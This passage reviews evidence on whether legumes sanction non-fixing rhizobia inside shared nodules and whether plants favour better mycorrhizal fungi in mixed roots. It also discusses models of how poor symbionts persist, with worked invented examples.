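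Underwood and Poole tested how small a difference peas respond to, using another strain that fixes about 67% as much nitrogen as the good one. This strain's nodules were smaller alongside the good strain than when it was the only strain on the plant (*P* = 0.02), but not alongside the mediocre strain. The mediocre strain's nodules were smaller alongside the 67% strain.

They also varied the ratio of the good strain to the mediocre one from 9:1 to 1:9. The more of a plant's nodules the mediocre strain occupied, the larger those nodules grew. In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The regulation of the legume symbiosis with nitrogen-fixing bacteria*, Underwood (2025) concludes that a cheat can evade sanctions if it occupies most of the nodules. "Evade" is a little strong, because the mediocre strain's nodules approached the size of the good strain's but did not reach it. The ratio experiment also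 did not include a strain that fixes no nitrogen, which a plant would have less reason to keep feeding however common it became.

A nodule shared equally by a good strain and a non-fixer should produce roughly half as much nitrogen as one with only the good strain. If a pea plant responds only to total output, these results suggest that it will treat the shared nodule like a mediocre one and punish it when better nodules are available.

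### What a sanction does inside a pea nodule

Underwood and colleagues first measured how sanctions affect nodules containing one strain. They gave each plant two of the three strains in equal numbers and harvested nodules after 28 days. They crushed each nodule and ran the contents through a flow cytometer, a machine that passes cells one at a time through a laser beam and records their colour and size. A red or green fluorescent marker identified the strain, and size distinguished bacteroids from undifferentiated bacteria. In pea, only the undifferentiated bacteria leave descendants.

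Nodules of the mediocre strain held about 4.3 million fewer bacteroids when the plant's other strain was the good one than when it was the non-fixer. Their undifferentiated bacteria were no less numerous but were smaller, a sign of starvation. Nodules that held only non-fixers contained many more undifferentiated bacteria than nodules of the good strain. The researchers suggest that these bacteria may feed on dying bacteroids, or that nitrogen fixation normally slows their division.

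The damage became visible later. At 28 days, the mediocre strain's nodules looked the same under the microscope whether or not the plant also carried the good strain. By 35 days, on plants with the good strain, the infected plant cells had lost their round shape and the infected region had shrunk back from the nodule's edge. By 42 days, the cells had also changed on plants without the good strain, but less.

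### Two strains in one pea nodule

Underwood and colleagues tested mixed nodules with the good strain and the non-fixer, the pair with the largest difference in fixation. They collected every mixed nodule they could identify on seven plants, 21 in all. If the plant punished individual cells, the non-fixing strain should have had fewer bacteroids and smaller undifferentiated bacteria than its partner. Neither difference was statistically significant.

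Microscope images from day 35 fit the same conclusion. Some mixed nodules showed no sign of a sanction, and their plant cells looked healthy whichever strain they held. In others, plant cells had lost their shape or burst, and this was as likely in cells with the nitrogen-fixing strain as in cells with the non-fixer.

Mixed nodules, however, held about 7.2 million fewer bacteroids than nodules with only the good strain and about 0.7 million more than nodules with only the non-fixer. Underwood and colleagues interpret this as an intermediate sanction. In their view, the plant supports a mixed nodule longer than a useless one because the mixed nodule supplies some nitrogen, but eventually cuts it back because other nodules supply more.

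The team's choice of nodules probably exaggerates the first of those differences. They took only the five largest single-strain nodules of each type from each plant, but took mixed nodules of every size because these were scarce. Some of the mixed nodules may therefore have held fewer bacteroids because they were younger. This bias cannot explain why mixed nodules held more bacteroids than non-fixing ones, because it would lower the counts for mixed nodules.

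### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal treatment

A test on 21 nodules can miss a real difference. The bacteria of the two strains in a mixed nodule differed in size by 511 units on the cytometer's scale, with a standard error of 267, which gives a *P* value of about 0.07, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Judging by the signs of the reported estimates, the fixing strain had larger bacteria and slightly more bacteroids, as expected if the host sanctions single cells.

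A rough 95% confidence interval for the size difference within nodules runs from −46 to 1,068 units, whereas bacteria in separate good and non-fixing nodules differed by about 3,300 units. The results are strong evidence against a sanction within nodules as severe as the one between nodules, but they are compatible with one up to about a third as severe.

The colours add some uncertainty, because the good strain always carried the red marker in these nodules and the non-fixer always carried the green one. The team checked that the markers did not affect how many nodules a strain occupied or how much nitrogen it fixed, but they used only four plants per comparison and did not report a check on counts within a shared nodule. Markers can greatly affect those counts. In *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis*, which used colour stains, the fixing strain appeared to occupy 31% of a mixed pea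 nodule with one marker and 75% with the other, and the researchers concluded that the method could not measure the strains' relative success. Flow cytometry is a different technique, but swapping the colours would have ruled out a similar problem.

### Does piggybacking pay?

Underwood and colleagues argue that a non-fixer benefits little from sharing a nodule with a good strain, because the plant punishes the mixed nodule as a whole. One of their results complicates this argument. On day 28, undifferentiated non-fixing bacteria in mixed nodules outnumbered undifferentiated fixing bacteria by about 189,000 per nodule (*P* = 0.0015). Of everything the team measured, this count comes closest to the number of descendants each strain might leave.

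The non-fixer gains by sharing a nodule only if it leaves more descendants from a shared nodule than from one of its own, and being ahead of its partner does not show that. On day 28 the opposite seemed to be true, because nodules with only non-fixers held about 6.5 million more undifferentiated bacteria than mixed nodules did. If that difference lasted, non-fixers would do best alone, and the plant's sanctions would hardly restrain them.

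The numbers probably do not last, given the collapse by day 56 in sanctioned pea nodules. Whether a non-fixing strain benefits from sharing a nodule depends on how many of its bacteria survive in each kind of nodule until the nodule breaks down. For example, a strain with 8 million undifferentiated bacteria in a nodule of its own and 1 million in a shared one (invented figures) would benefit from sharing only if each bacterium in the shared nodule were more than eight times as likely to survive. That is possible if the plant cuts off useless nodules early and severely, but Underwood and colleagues did not count bacteria in mixed nodules after day 28.

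Their argument also applies only when the non-fixer takes up a substantial part of the nodule, as they acknowledge. If a nodule's output falls in proportion to the non-fixer's share, a strain that occupies a third of the nodule would reduce output to about 67% of normal. Peas punish nodules at that level when better ones are available, but nobody has tested whether peas respond to a nodule at 90%. A non-fixer that occupied a tenth of a nodule might therefore escape punishment, though it would usually have fewer descendants there too.

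A strain could avoid that limit by leaving most of the bacteroid-filled cells to its partner and multiplying in undifferentiated form. It would occupy little of the nitrogen-fixing tissue, so it would hardly reduce the nodule's output, yet it could still release many bacteria into the soil. The surplus of undifferentiated non-fixers suggests that something like this may happen to a small extent even with a mutant that has no special means of staying undifferentiated.

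### A larger pea experiment with a different result

Wendlandt, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *Managing Friends and Foes*, found evidence that peas do favour the better strain within a nodule. They studied one wild and one domesticated pea line, using the same parent strain of rhizobia as Underwood and colleagues. Their non-fixing mutant lacked *dctA*, a gene for importing the carbon compounds that power nitrogen fixation. They swapped the red and green markers between strains and measured how much of each nodule's cross-section each strain occupied.

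The researchers mainly wanted to see whether insect attack changes how a plant treats its rhizobia. Four weeks after adding the bacteria, they put aphids on some plants for three days, and they harvested all the plants about two weeks later. In mixed nodules on plants without aphids, the fixing strain occupied 39% more area than the non-fixer, or about 58% of their combined area. On plants with aphids, the two strains occupied similar areas. The analysis covered 1,040 mixed nodules, 343 of them from aphid-free plants, so it could detect a much smaller difference than a test on 21 could.

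The plant may not have caused the difference. A mutant that cannot import its main carbon source might grow less regardless of what the plant does, although Wendlandt and colleagues cite evidence that such mutants reach normal densities in nodules. The image software may also have mistaken two touching nodules for one mixed nodule. Nodules with only the fixing strain were about twice the size of those with only the non-fixing strain on the same plants, so such mistakes would make the fixing strain appear to occupy more of a "mixed" nodule.

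Either problem should also have affected the plants with aphids, but the difference disappeared in those plants. Their single-strain nodules still differed in size, so touching nodules would still have produced a false advantage for the fixing strain. The plant's condition therefore seems to matter. Among plants exposed to virus-carrying aphids, those that favoured the fixing strain more within nodules also had more virus in their shoots. This could mean that defence and sanctions compete for resources, but the evidence is weak (20 plants, *P* = 0.046).

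Even if the plant did cause the 39% difference, sharing a nodule would still partly protect the non-fixer, because the fixing strain's advantage was 103% when the two strains occupied separate nodules. Also, the area a strain occupies in a pea nodule mainly reflects its bacteroids, which leave no descendants. Wendlandt and colleagues counted living bacteria in 65 nodules and found only a moderate correlation with nodule size (*r* = 0.37), though they mention unpublished work that found a positive correlation between a strain's area and its living bacteria within mixed nodules.

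The two pea results may therefore be compatible. A fixing strain could fill somewhat more of a shared nodule with bacteroids while the non-fixer produced more of the undifferentiated bacteria that return to the soil. A 39% difference in area could also have developed after day 28, when Underwood and colleagues made their counts.

### Alfalfa

Checcucci and colleagues argued that a non-fixing strain can escape sanctions in alfalfa by sharing a nodule with a good strain. They cited evidence that the non-fixer outnumbered its partner in some nodules, and that nitrogen fixation was about as high in plants that received both strains as in plants that received only a good one.

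The team based each nitrogen fixation estimate on only three or four samples, so it could easily have missed a substantial drop. The plant might also have kept up its nitrogen supply by feeding the fixing strain's cells more. That would be a sanction within the nodule, and the non-fixing strain would not be hidden from it.

The strains were also not near-isogenic. The non-fixer, AK83, is a natural strain that lacks a large set of genes found in its partners. It also carries a gene resembling one for an enzyme that destroys some of the peptides alfalfa uses to turn bacteria into bacteroids. AK83 did form bacteroids in this experiment, but Checcucci and colleagues suggest that it might resist the change in other alfalfa varieties, where it could multiply undifferentiated while its partner fixed nitrogen. AK83 is usually less numerous than its partner in mixed alfalfa nodules, but this could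 be due to a sanction, weaker growth or the genes it lacks.

Evidence on single-strain nodules in close relatives of alfalfa is also divided. Checcucci and colleagues cite split-root experiments on *Medicago* that found no sanctions against single nodules. But Chen and colleagues, who simulated cheating with mutants and by replacing nitrogen with argon, found that *Medicago truncatula* does inhibit rhizobia that fail to fix nitrogen. Underwood and Poole cite a 2025 study by Brar and colleagues that reports that non-fixing bacteria escape sanctions in alfalfa nodules.

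A non-fixer may even help its partner in some mixed nodules. *Exploring the cooperation between nitrogen-fixing and non-fixing alfalfa rhizobia* suggests that some inefficient strains carry an enzyme that breaks down nitric oxide, a reactive gas that stresses the bacteria in a nodule. The fixing strain and the plant then both do better. If this is common, a plant might lose by killing off a strain that fixes no nitrogen.

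### Common bean and soybean

Non-fixers showed their clearest advantage in common bean. *Applying Reversible Mutations of Nodulation and Nitrogen-Fixation Genes to Study Social Cheating* (Ling, Zheng and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with a *Rhizobium etli* mutant whose *nifA*, a gene that switches on the genes for nitrogen fixation, had been disabled. The researchers soaked bean seedlings in an equal mixture of the mutant and its parent and examined the nodules after 30 days. In mixed nodules, the mutant was at least twice as numerous as the parent.

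One version of the mutant could revert to normal by losing the DNA the researchers had inserted. If the plant strongly favoured bacteria that fix nitrogen, reverted bacteria should have become common in nodules. Only about 8% had reverted, whether or not the parent strain shared the nodule. When the team used the same method on a gene the bacteria need to form nodules, about 98% had reverted in nodules the mutant formed alone. The method can therefore detect strong selection, but it detected little for nitrogen fixation.

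This does not show that sharing protected the mutant, because there was no sign of a penalty: nodules that held only the mutant weighed as much as those that held only the parent. Ling and colleagues suggest that a sanction might have appeared if the plants had grown longer. The mutant also had an advantage before any nitrogen fixation began. It had about 48% of the nodules to itself, while the parent had less than 15%. The same unexplained advantage, rather than energy saved by not fixing nitrogen, might account for its success inside mixed nodules.

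The nitrogen measurements are also puzzling. Nodules from plants with both strains showed as much nitrogen-fixing activity per gram as nodules from plants with only the parent. If activity had been proportional to the parent's share of the bacteria, it would have been little more than a quarter as high. Ling and colleagues propose that the parent worked harder to compensate, possibly to keep the nodule from being punished, but they did not test this. If they are right, a cooperator that shares a nodule loses reward and also has to do its partner's work.

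Underwood and colleagues describe a 2020 soybean study by Agtuca and others that compared sectors with fixing bacteria to sectors with non-fixing bacteria in the same nodule. The sectors did not differ significantly in their metabolites, the small molecules that cells make and use. This suggests that soybean does not treat the two kinds of cell very differently, but it is indirect evidence about sanctions. Neighbouring cells may exchange enough nutrients to look alike chemically, and a metabolite profile does not show how many bacteria of each strain survive.

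### Why the results differ among legumes

The table sets these results beside the evidence for punishment of single cells in *Acmispon*, *Lotus* and *Mimosa*.

| Host | Does the nodule keep growing? | Can bacteroids reproduce? | Main measurement | Result in mixed nodules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Acmispon* and *Lotus* | No | Yes | Structure of plant cells | Cells with the ineffective strain die early |
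| *Mimosa* | Yes | Some can | Living and dead bacteria, to day 35 | Non-fixers die |
| Soybean | No | Yes | Metabolites | No significant difference |
| Common bean | No | Yes | Living bacteria, day 30 | Non-fixers more numerous |
| Alfalfa | Yes | No | Living bacteria and DNA, about day 28 | Non-fixer usually less numerous |
| Pea, Underwood and colleagues | Yes | No | Bacteroids and bacteria, day 28; plant cells, day 35 | Plant cells decline together; more undifferentiated non-fixers |
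| Pea, Wendlandt and colleagues | Yes | No | Area occupied, about day 43 | Fixers occupy more, but only without aphids |

The explanation with the most theory behind it is that bacteroids can reproduce in some legumes but not in others. Denison argues that punishing single cells in pea would do little to improve the bacteria in the soil, because pea bacteroids cannot reproduce. Quides and colleagues add that undifferentiated bacteria fix no nitrogen even when they belong to a good strain, so a plant that punished them according to nitrogen output could not tell good strains from bad.

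This explains why such a sanction might have little effect on how the bacteria evolve in pea, but not why a pea plant would lack one. The plant would save carbon by cutting off cells that return no nitrogen, whatever happened to the bacteria afterwards. The explanation also fits soybean poorly, because soybean bacteroids can reproduce and yet the metabolite study found no difference between sectors. Underwood and colleagues conclude that at least some legumes lack sanctions on single cells for another reason.

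Nodule type does not predict whether a legume punishes single cells. *Mimosa* nodules keep growing at the tip, as pea nodules do, but *Mimosa* provides some of the strongest evidence for single-cell punishment. Soybean and common bean nodules stop growing, as *Lotus* nodules do, but these plants show no such punishment.

Timing probably explains some of the disagreement. A study of *Mimosa* that stopped at two weeks would have found no sanction within nodules. The bean experiment ended on day 30, before the plant had visibly punished even the nodules that held only non-fixers. Timing explains the pea microscopy less convincingly, because the cells in some mixed nodules were already breaking down on day 35 and both strains were affected.

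The studies also measured different things. In the same 21 pea nodules, the two strains had similar numbers of bacteroids, but the non-fixer had more undifferentiated bacteria. A researcher who measured only area or metabolites would miss this difference. The mutants varied too: the *Mimosa* study and the smaller pea study disrupted *nifH*, while the larger pea study and the bean study disrupted genes that act earlier, in carbon uptake and gene control.

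Species may still differ, because non-fixers died so completely in *Mimosa* that a similar response in pea would have been hard to miss, even in 21 nodules. But the two pea experiments used the same species and the same parent strain, so differences between species cannot explain why their results disagree. Researchers could test this by inoculating peas with a *nifH* mutant and its parent, swapping the markers between them, and counting the undifferentiated bacteria of each strain in mixed nodules until the nodules break down. The same counts from single-strain nodules on those plants would show whether the non-fixer gains by sharing a nodule.

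## Fungi that mingle in the same root

A pea plant that cannot distinguish between two strains inside a nodule can still treat that nodule differently from other nodules. Mycorrhizal roots have no such compartments, and the results of two well-known experiments seem to conflict on whether a plant can favour the better fungus when several mingle in the same stretch of root.

### What counts as a module in a root

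The roots of most crops contain a mix of arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi that differ in how much they help the plant (Verbruggen and Kiers, 2010, *Evolutionary ecology of mycorrhizal functional diversity in agricultural systems*). Each fungus trades with the plant through arbuscules inside single root cells. If a plant could adjust the carbon it supplies to each arbuscule according to the phosphorus arriving there, it could reward two fungi in the same root separately. If it can adjust only the supply to a whole length of root, that length acts as a module, and every fungus in it benefits from the phosphorus the others deliver.

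The fungi are also hard to count as separate partners. Katula, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel selection theory informs context-dependent mycorrhizal functioning*, point out that the fungal threads have no internal walls, so thousands of nuclei move through shared fluid, and that one network can fuse with another. A plant that rewarded a single thread might therefore be feeding a mixture of genomes.

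Another complication is that both plant and fungus can have several partners at once, as Kiers and van der Heijden (2006) point out in *Mutualistic Stability in the Arbuscular Mycorrhizal Symbiosis*. Rhizobia in a nodule depend on one plant for carbon, but a fungus connected to three plants could lose its supply from one and live on the other two.

### Onions with divided roots

Bever, Richardson and colleagues (2009), in *Preferential allocation to beneficial symbiont with spatial structure maintains mycorrhizal mutualism*, compared fungi that lived apart on one plant with fungi that lived together. They divided the roots of a wild onion, *Allium vineale*, between two adjoining pots. An unnamed species of *Glomus* made the onions grow larger, while the other fungus, *Gigaspora margarita*, did not.

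In the first experiment, the researchers split each plant's roots between two pots, with a different fungus in each. After nine weeks they exposed the leaves to radioactive carbon dioxide for half an hour, then harvested six plants at each of four times, from two hours to four days later. At two hours, more than 80% of the labelled carbon was still in the leaves. Over the following days, more of it reached the roots with *Glomus* than the roots with *Gigaspora* (*P* < 0.05), and more reached the *Glomus* threads in the soil. The two halves of the root system weighed about the same, so the difference was not due to the plant growing more root on the *Glomus* side.

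In the second experiment, which lasted six months, the team measured how well the fungi reproduced by multiplying the number of spores by their average volume. Onion roots die back at the end of the season, which forces the fungi to form spores. Some plants had one fungus in each pot, while others had a mixture in both. Both arrangements started with the same total amount of each fungus.

*Glomus* produced a greater volume of spores than *Gigaspora* when the fungi were apart, but a smaller volume when they were mixed. Its spores were also smaller in the mixture, which suggests that *Glomus* was short of resources.

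Bever and colleagues found the same reversal in a prairie onion, *Allium cernuum*, with two other fungi (*P* = 0.04). The better partner was *Scutellospora fulgida* and the poorer one was a species of *Glomus*, so the first result was not due to a general advantage of *Glomus* in separate pots. The reversal was weaker this time. The two prairie fungi differed less in how much they helped the plant, and the prairie soil contained far more phosphorus, which may have made the plants less responsive to the difference.

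The team inferred that onions do not control their carbon at the scale of single arbuscules. The evidence is indirect, because they traced carbon only in plants whose fungi were separated. In the mixtures, they counted spores. *Gigaspora* might have done better in the mixtures because the plant could not tell the fungi apart, or because it outcompeted *Glomus* even though *Glomus* received more carbon.

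### Carbon in mixed *Medicago* roots

In 2011 Toby Kiers, Marie Duhamel and colleagues published an experiment that did trace carbon in mixed roots. Duhamel (2013) reprints it with the full methods in her doctoral thesis, *Evolution of the cooperation and consequences of a decrease in plant diversity*. The host was *Medicago truncatula*, the small legume that Chen and colleagues also used. The three fungi were all *Glomus* species, chosen because close relatives would differ less in ways unrelated to trade.

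*G. intraradices* was the cooperative species. *G. aggregatum* and *G. custos* helped the plant less and put more of their carbon into storage or spores. Neither was a parasite, since plants with either one grew at least as well as plants with no fungus.

The researchers grew plants with mixtures of two or all three fungal species. After ten weeks, they kept the plants for six hours in air whose carbon dioxide contained mostly carbon-13, a heavier form of carbon, and harvested roots over the following hours. They extracted RNA from the roots because cells make it continuously, so it picks up new carbon quickly. They then spun the RNA at high speed to separate RNA with more carbon-13 from RNA with less, and used genetic markers to identify which fungus the RNA in each fraction came from.

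In both mixtures, the RNA of *G. intraradices* contained significantly more of the new carbon than the RNA of its competitors. The two less cooperative species did not differ from each other. They were also less abundant where *G. intraradices* was present, *G. aggregatum* by 36.7% and *G. custos* by 85%. Duhamel and her colleagues accepted that competition between the fungi, rather than a change in the plant's supply, might have caused these declines.

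The RNA result has a similar weakness. A fungus that makes RNA faster will pick up labelled carbon faster, even if the plant supplies every fungus equally. A second experiment dealt with part of this problem by comparing threads of a single species. The team grew roots in one compartment of a divided dish and let the fungus spread from the roots into two other compartments, one of which contained more phosphorus. They gave the roots radioactive sugar and measured how much reached the threads in each compartment.

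With *G. intraradices*, threads that had even a small amount of phosphorus received about ten times as much carbon as threads that had none. Both sets of threads belonged to the same species, so the plant could not have been responding to the fungus's identity, just as the argon experiment in soybean ruled out a response to the strain.

The extra phosphorus did not change how much carbon *G. aggregatum* received. This species stores much of its phosphorus in long chains that the plant cannot use, and the roots gave it more than twice as much carbon per unit of phosphorus they received. Its threads may have had more phosphorus without delivering much more to the plant, which would then have had little to respond to.

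Threads that have phosphorus may grow faster and draw more sugar out of the root without the plant choosing between them. This would make little difference to how the symbionts evolve, as with the dying cells in *Mimosa*.

### How both results could be right

One team measured carbon and the other measured spores. Bever's model in *Preferential allocation, physio-evolutionary feedbacks, and the stability and environmental patterns of mutualism* (2015) shows how the better fungus in a mixed root could lose even if the plant favours it.

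In the model, both fungi get some carbon before the plant can judge them. The plant then sends an extra amount, *C*, towards the better fungus, but some of it leaks to the other. The fidelity, *f*, is the fraction that the poorer fungus cannot reach. The fitness of the poorer fungus is

*W*ₚ = 1 + (1 − *f*)*Ce*

and the fitness of the better one is

*W*ᵦ = 1 − *b* + (1 − *d*)*Ce*

Here *e* is the growth that the poorer fungus gets from each unit of extra carbon. Delivering phosphorus reduces the better fungus's basic growth by *b* and its growth on the extra carbon by a fraction *d*. Subtracting one line from the other gives (*f* − *d*)*Ce* − *b*. The better fungus can therefore win only if *f* is greater than *d* and the plant sends enough extra carbon to make up for *b*.

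In an invented example, *b* and *d* are both 0.2 and *C* and *e* are both 1. If the fungi are on separate roots and *f* is 0.9, the better fungus has a fitness of 1.6 and the poorer one 1.1. Bever expects fidelity to fall as fungi mingle. If mixing lowers *f* to 0.3, the better fungus can still draw on 1 unit of extra carbon and the poorer one on only 0.7, but the poorer one now has the higher fitness, 1.7 against 1.6. A researcher who traced carbon in the mixed root would conclude that the plant favours the better fungus, even though spore counts would show the poorer one taking over.

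This cannot be the whole explanation, because the less cooperative fungi in *Medicago* were also less abundant in the mixtures. The choice of fungi probably matters. *Gigaspora* and *Glomus* are not close relatives, and *Gigaspora* may be the stronger competitor for reasons unrelated to the phosphorus it withholds. That is less likely to be the full explanation, though, because the poorer fungus also won in the prairie onions, and it was a different species.

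The *Medicago* fungi, too, may differ in more than how cooperative they are. *Physiological and transcriptomic response of Medicago truncatula* reports that *G. aggregatum* switches on defence genes in the plant's shoots, while *Rhizophagus irregularis*, the current name for the cooperative fungus, increases the activity of a sugar transporter gene in the roots. The plant may be treating *G. aggregatum* as a disease, or the fungus may be helping the plant by preparing its defences. If the plant is treating it as a disease, some of the discrimination in mixed *Medicago* roots could depend on what the fungus is rather than on how much phosphorus it brings.

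The hosts may also differ in how well they discriminate against cheaters. *The Coexistence of Hosts with Different Abilities to Discriminate against Cheater Partners* (Steidinger and Bever, 2014) cites several studies that found such differences between plant species. An onion might control its carbon less precisely than *Medicago* does.

It is also unclear how thoroughly the fungi were mixed. Duhamel and her colleagues added the species together, but after ten weeks one might have dominated some stretches of root and another the rest. They ground up each root system before sampling it, so the carbon result would look the same whether the plant distinguished neighbouring arbuscules or only neighbouring stretches of root. They argued that discrimination would have to work at about a centimetre or less, because fungi mingle so closely. The divided dish gives this some support, because both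 sets of threads were attached to the same root, but it did not show how far apart they entered it.

Tracing carbon and counting spores in the same mixed roots, with both hosts and both sets of fungi, would separate most of these explanations.

### When clustering leaves a plant without a choice

The onion experiments suggest that cooperation needs fungi to live in patches. Theorists have often argued the same about mutualism in general, but *Strategy Diversity Stabilizes Mutualism through Investment Cycles, Phase Polymorphism, and Spatial Bubbles* notes that independent models have failed to confirm that patches are necessary. In 2012, Verbruggen, El Mouden and colleagues showed in *Spatial structure and interspecific cooperation* that patches can even work against cooperation, because a plant surrounded by a single fungus has no better one to reward. Whether patches help or harm cooperation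 depends on how precisely the host can direct its rewards.

To see why, suppose that a better and a poorer fungus are equally common overall, and that a plant gives the better one three times as much carbon when it can supply the two separately and gives both the same amount when it cannot. The table shows how much carbon the better fungus gets relative to the poorer one.

| Where the fungi live | Plant can adjust only whole stretches of root | Plant can adjust single arbuscules |
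|---|---|---|
| Both in every stretch | 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Both on every plant, in separate stretches | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Only one on each plant | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

If delivering phosphorus takes a fifth of the better fungus's carbon, that fungus loses wherever the plant gives both fungi equal carbon. Separating the fungi within a root system therefore helps a plant with coarse control, because the phosphorus from each stretch of root then comes from one fungus, but it doesn't help a plant with fine control. If the fungi are on separate plants, neither kind of plant can choose between them. Soil patches smaller than a root system can separate the fungi within a plant, and larger patches can separate them between plants.

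The last row leaves out one benefit of clustering. A plant with only the better fungus should grow larger and have more carbon to give, and all the carbon it gives goes to relatives of the fungus that did the work. This could make up for the lack of choice if the extra growth is large enough, as it could in a nodule founded by clones.

Verbruggen and colleagues also tested their model by putting closely related cooperative and less cooperative fungi on the same hosts and following their abundance over several fungal generations. They found that the more cooperative fungus did relatively better when they mixed the soil, the reverse of what happened in the onions. This result would follow from the table if the hosts had fine control, or if mixing brought both fungi to plants that would otherwise have met only one, while leaving the two fungi in separate stretches of root.

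In Erol Akçay's 2017 model, *Population structure reduces benefits from partner choice in mutualistic symbiosis*, each host meets little local variety when symbionts are strongly clustered, so it gains less from being able to choose between partners. If maintaining that ability uses any of the plant's resources, selection might then weaken it.

Natural soil seems to contain patches at several scales. Bever and colleagues cite surveys in which the mix of fungi varied within the roots of one plant and over a few centimetres of soil. They predicted that ploughing would break up these patches and help poor fungi to spread, and cited as evidence the less beneficial fungi in conventionally farmed fields. The soil-mixing result suggests that ploughing could also have the opposite effect. Farmers who plough often add fertiliser as well, and Bever reports that plants favour the better fungus less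 as phosphorus in the soil increases. Fertiliser may therefore be a bigger cause of poor fungi in farmland than ploughing.

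## Do shared infections explain why poor symbionts persist?

Rhizobia that fix little or no nitrogen are widespread, though they should become rare in the soil if legumes starve the nodules that give them little nitrogen. In their lupine study, Denison and colleagues asked why sanctions had not reduced cheats to negligible numbers, and whether mixed nodules were common enough to protect them. Population models show that sharing nodules can keep poor symbionts in a population, but only under particular assumptions. Several explanations that don't involve sharing fit much of the same evidence.

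If every symbiont cooperated, a host would gain nothing by telling them apart, so sanctions that worked perfectly would remove the variation that makes them useful. Christian and Bever (2018), in *Carbon allocation and competition maintain variation in plant root mutualisms*, trace this difficulty to Foster and Kokko's 2006 model of how cooperation and partner choice evolve together.

A poor partner is not necessarily a cheat. The review *Cheaters must prosper* (2015) counts a partner as a cheat only if its behaviour raises its own relative fitness. It found many reports of low-quality partners but very little fitness data showing that they were cheats. Christian and Bever do cite a study in which the less helpful rhizobia were fitter. The distinction matters because a strain that gains fitness by fixing no nitrogen can maintain itself, while one that gains nothing will disappear unless something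 keeps replacing it.

### How one population can split into two types

*Mixed infections may promote diversification of mutualistic symbionts* (Friesen and Mathias 2010) proposed that shared infections create both effective and less effective strains. *Trade-offs repel temptation* (Mathias and Friesen 2007) had already described the underlying trade-off, in which a rhizobium that spends more energy on fixing nitrogen can store less for its own survival. According to Christian and Bever's summary of the 2010 model, more frequent co-infection makes symbionts more likely to diversify because it gives less effective strains more chances to exploit effective ones.

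Theorists call this kind of split evolutionary branching. Suppose mutations change the amount of nitrogen a strain fixes in small steps, and the population evolves towards an intermediate amount. If strains that fix slightly more and those that fix slightly less both do better than the majority, the population splits into two groups that evolve to fix increasingly different amounts.

Fujita, Aoki and Kawaguchi (2014), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Nitrogen Fixation in the Legume–Rhizobia Symbiosis*, worked out when this happens. In their model, a strain's fixation *x* runs from 0 to 1, and its fitness is

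*w* = *B*(*X*) × *C*(*x*)

Here *X* is the average fixation across all the nodules on the plant. *B* rises with *X* because a plant with more nitrogen feeds all its nodules better. *C* represents what the strain loses by fixing nitrogen, and it falls as the strain's own fixation, *x*, rises. In the simplest version, *B* is 1 + *bX* and *C* is 1 − *cx*. Fixation can then evolve from nothing only if *c* is less than *b*/*n*, where *n* is the number of nodules, because one strain's extra fixation raises the plant's average by only 1/*n* as much.

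With these linear relationships, the population never splits into high and low fixers. It can split if each extra unit of fixation directly reduces a strain's fitness by less than the one before. A strain that fixes a moderate amount then takes the largest reductions without going on to the units that reduce fitness least, so it can do worse than both full fixers and strains that fix nothing. Simulations of this version usually ended with those two extremes living together.

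In some simulations, the fixers depended on the non-fixers. When Fujita and colleagues removed the non-fixers, the remaining strains gradually lost their ability to fix nitrogen. The plant now had plenty of nitrogen, so a little more increased its growth proportionally less, and strains that fixed slightly less did better. In other simulations, the fixers persisted with or without non-fixers.

Every nodule in these simulations held a single strain. Sharing a plant was enough for both fixers and non-fixers to persist, so the presence of non-fixers in a field is not by itself evidence of mixed nodules.

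### Adding shared nodules

Fujita and colleagues then let two strains colonise a fraction *β* of the nodules. The strains divide each shared nodule in proportion to their values of *C*, so a non-fixer takes the larger part.

With one of their sets of values and five nodules per plant, their equations give a fixer in a population of full fixers a fitness of 4.35 when it has a nodule to itself. A rare non-fixer alone in a nodule gets 4.20, because the plant has less nitrogen and feeds the non-fixer less. When two fixers share a nodule, each gets 2.18, but a non-fixer that shares with a fixer gets 2.45. The non-fixer can invade once two strains occupy about 22% of nodules, because its advantage of 0.27 in shared nodules then outweighs its disadvantage of 0.15 when alone.

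The earlier estimate was that two bacteria entered only about 7% of pea nodules, while Checcucci and colleagues found both strains in at least 27% of their alfalfa nodules. The values of *b* and *c* are invented, so the threshold for a real plant could be almost anything.

When fixing nitrogen is twice as great a burden, the result seems to reverse. Fixers and non-fixers coexist when fewer than about 21% of nodules contain two strains, and above that level the non-fixers vanish. Fujita and colleagues therefore write that mixed nodules can make cheats disappear, but just above the threshold, their equations lead to a single type that fixes only about 18% of the maximum. If more than two-thirds of nodules are shared, fixation never evolves. Across the whole model, sharing made nitrogen fixation harder to sustain but did not much widen the range of conditions in which fixers and non-fixers coexist.

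The model also leaves out the kind of protection found in figs. It represents sanctions by making *C* fall less steeply, so they respond to each strain's own fixation, even in a shared nodule. A non-fixer there gains by taking up more room, and its partner's fixation does not protect it from sanctions. A sanction on the whole nodule would presumably make sharing more valuable to a non-fixer.

Fujita and colleagues point out a more basic problem. Their model assumes that non-fixers multiply faster than fixers on the same plant, but in experiments with two strains, the fixers usually do as well or better. If they reverse the assumption, the model predicts that all rhizobia will fix as much as they can, which does not happen in nature.

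### Rewards that level off

Steidinger and Bever (2016), in *Host discrimination in modular mutualisms*, centred their model on how the host responds to each module. They treated the modules as small populations within a larger meta-population. Steidinger (2015) explained in a conference talk on the model that cheats tend to outcompete mutualists within a module when helping the host lowers a symbiont's own fitness, but the host can offset this by sending more resources to modules with more mutualists.

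In the model, the more partners each module has, the more resources the host has to direct preferentially to maintain the same population of mutualists. Mixed colonisation can let the two types coexist in the model only if the reward saturates, meaning that each additional mutualist in a module adds less than the one before.

An invented example suggests why saturation matters. Suppose three founders share a module, and each one that cooperates loses a fixed 0.4 units by doing so. The table shows how much a founder adds to its own reward by cooperating.

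| Other founders that cooperate | Added reward, straight-line rule | Added reward, saturating rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| One | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Two | 0.33 | 0.10 |

Under the straight-line rule, a founder always loses more by cooperating than it gains, so cooperators die out. If it lost 0.3 instead of 0.4, cooperating would always be worthwhile and cheats would die out instead. Under the saturating rule, a founder that loses 0.4 by cooperating gains 0.60 if both its partners cheat, but only 0.10 if both cooperate. Each type does better when it is rare, so both persist, and with random mixing the population settles at about 35% cooperators.

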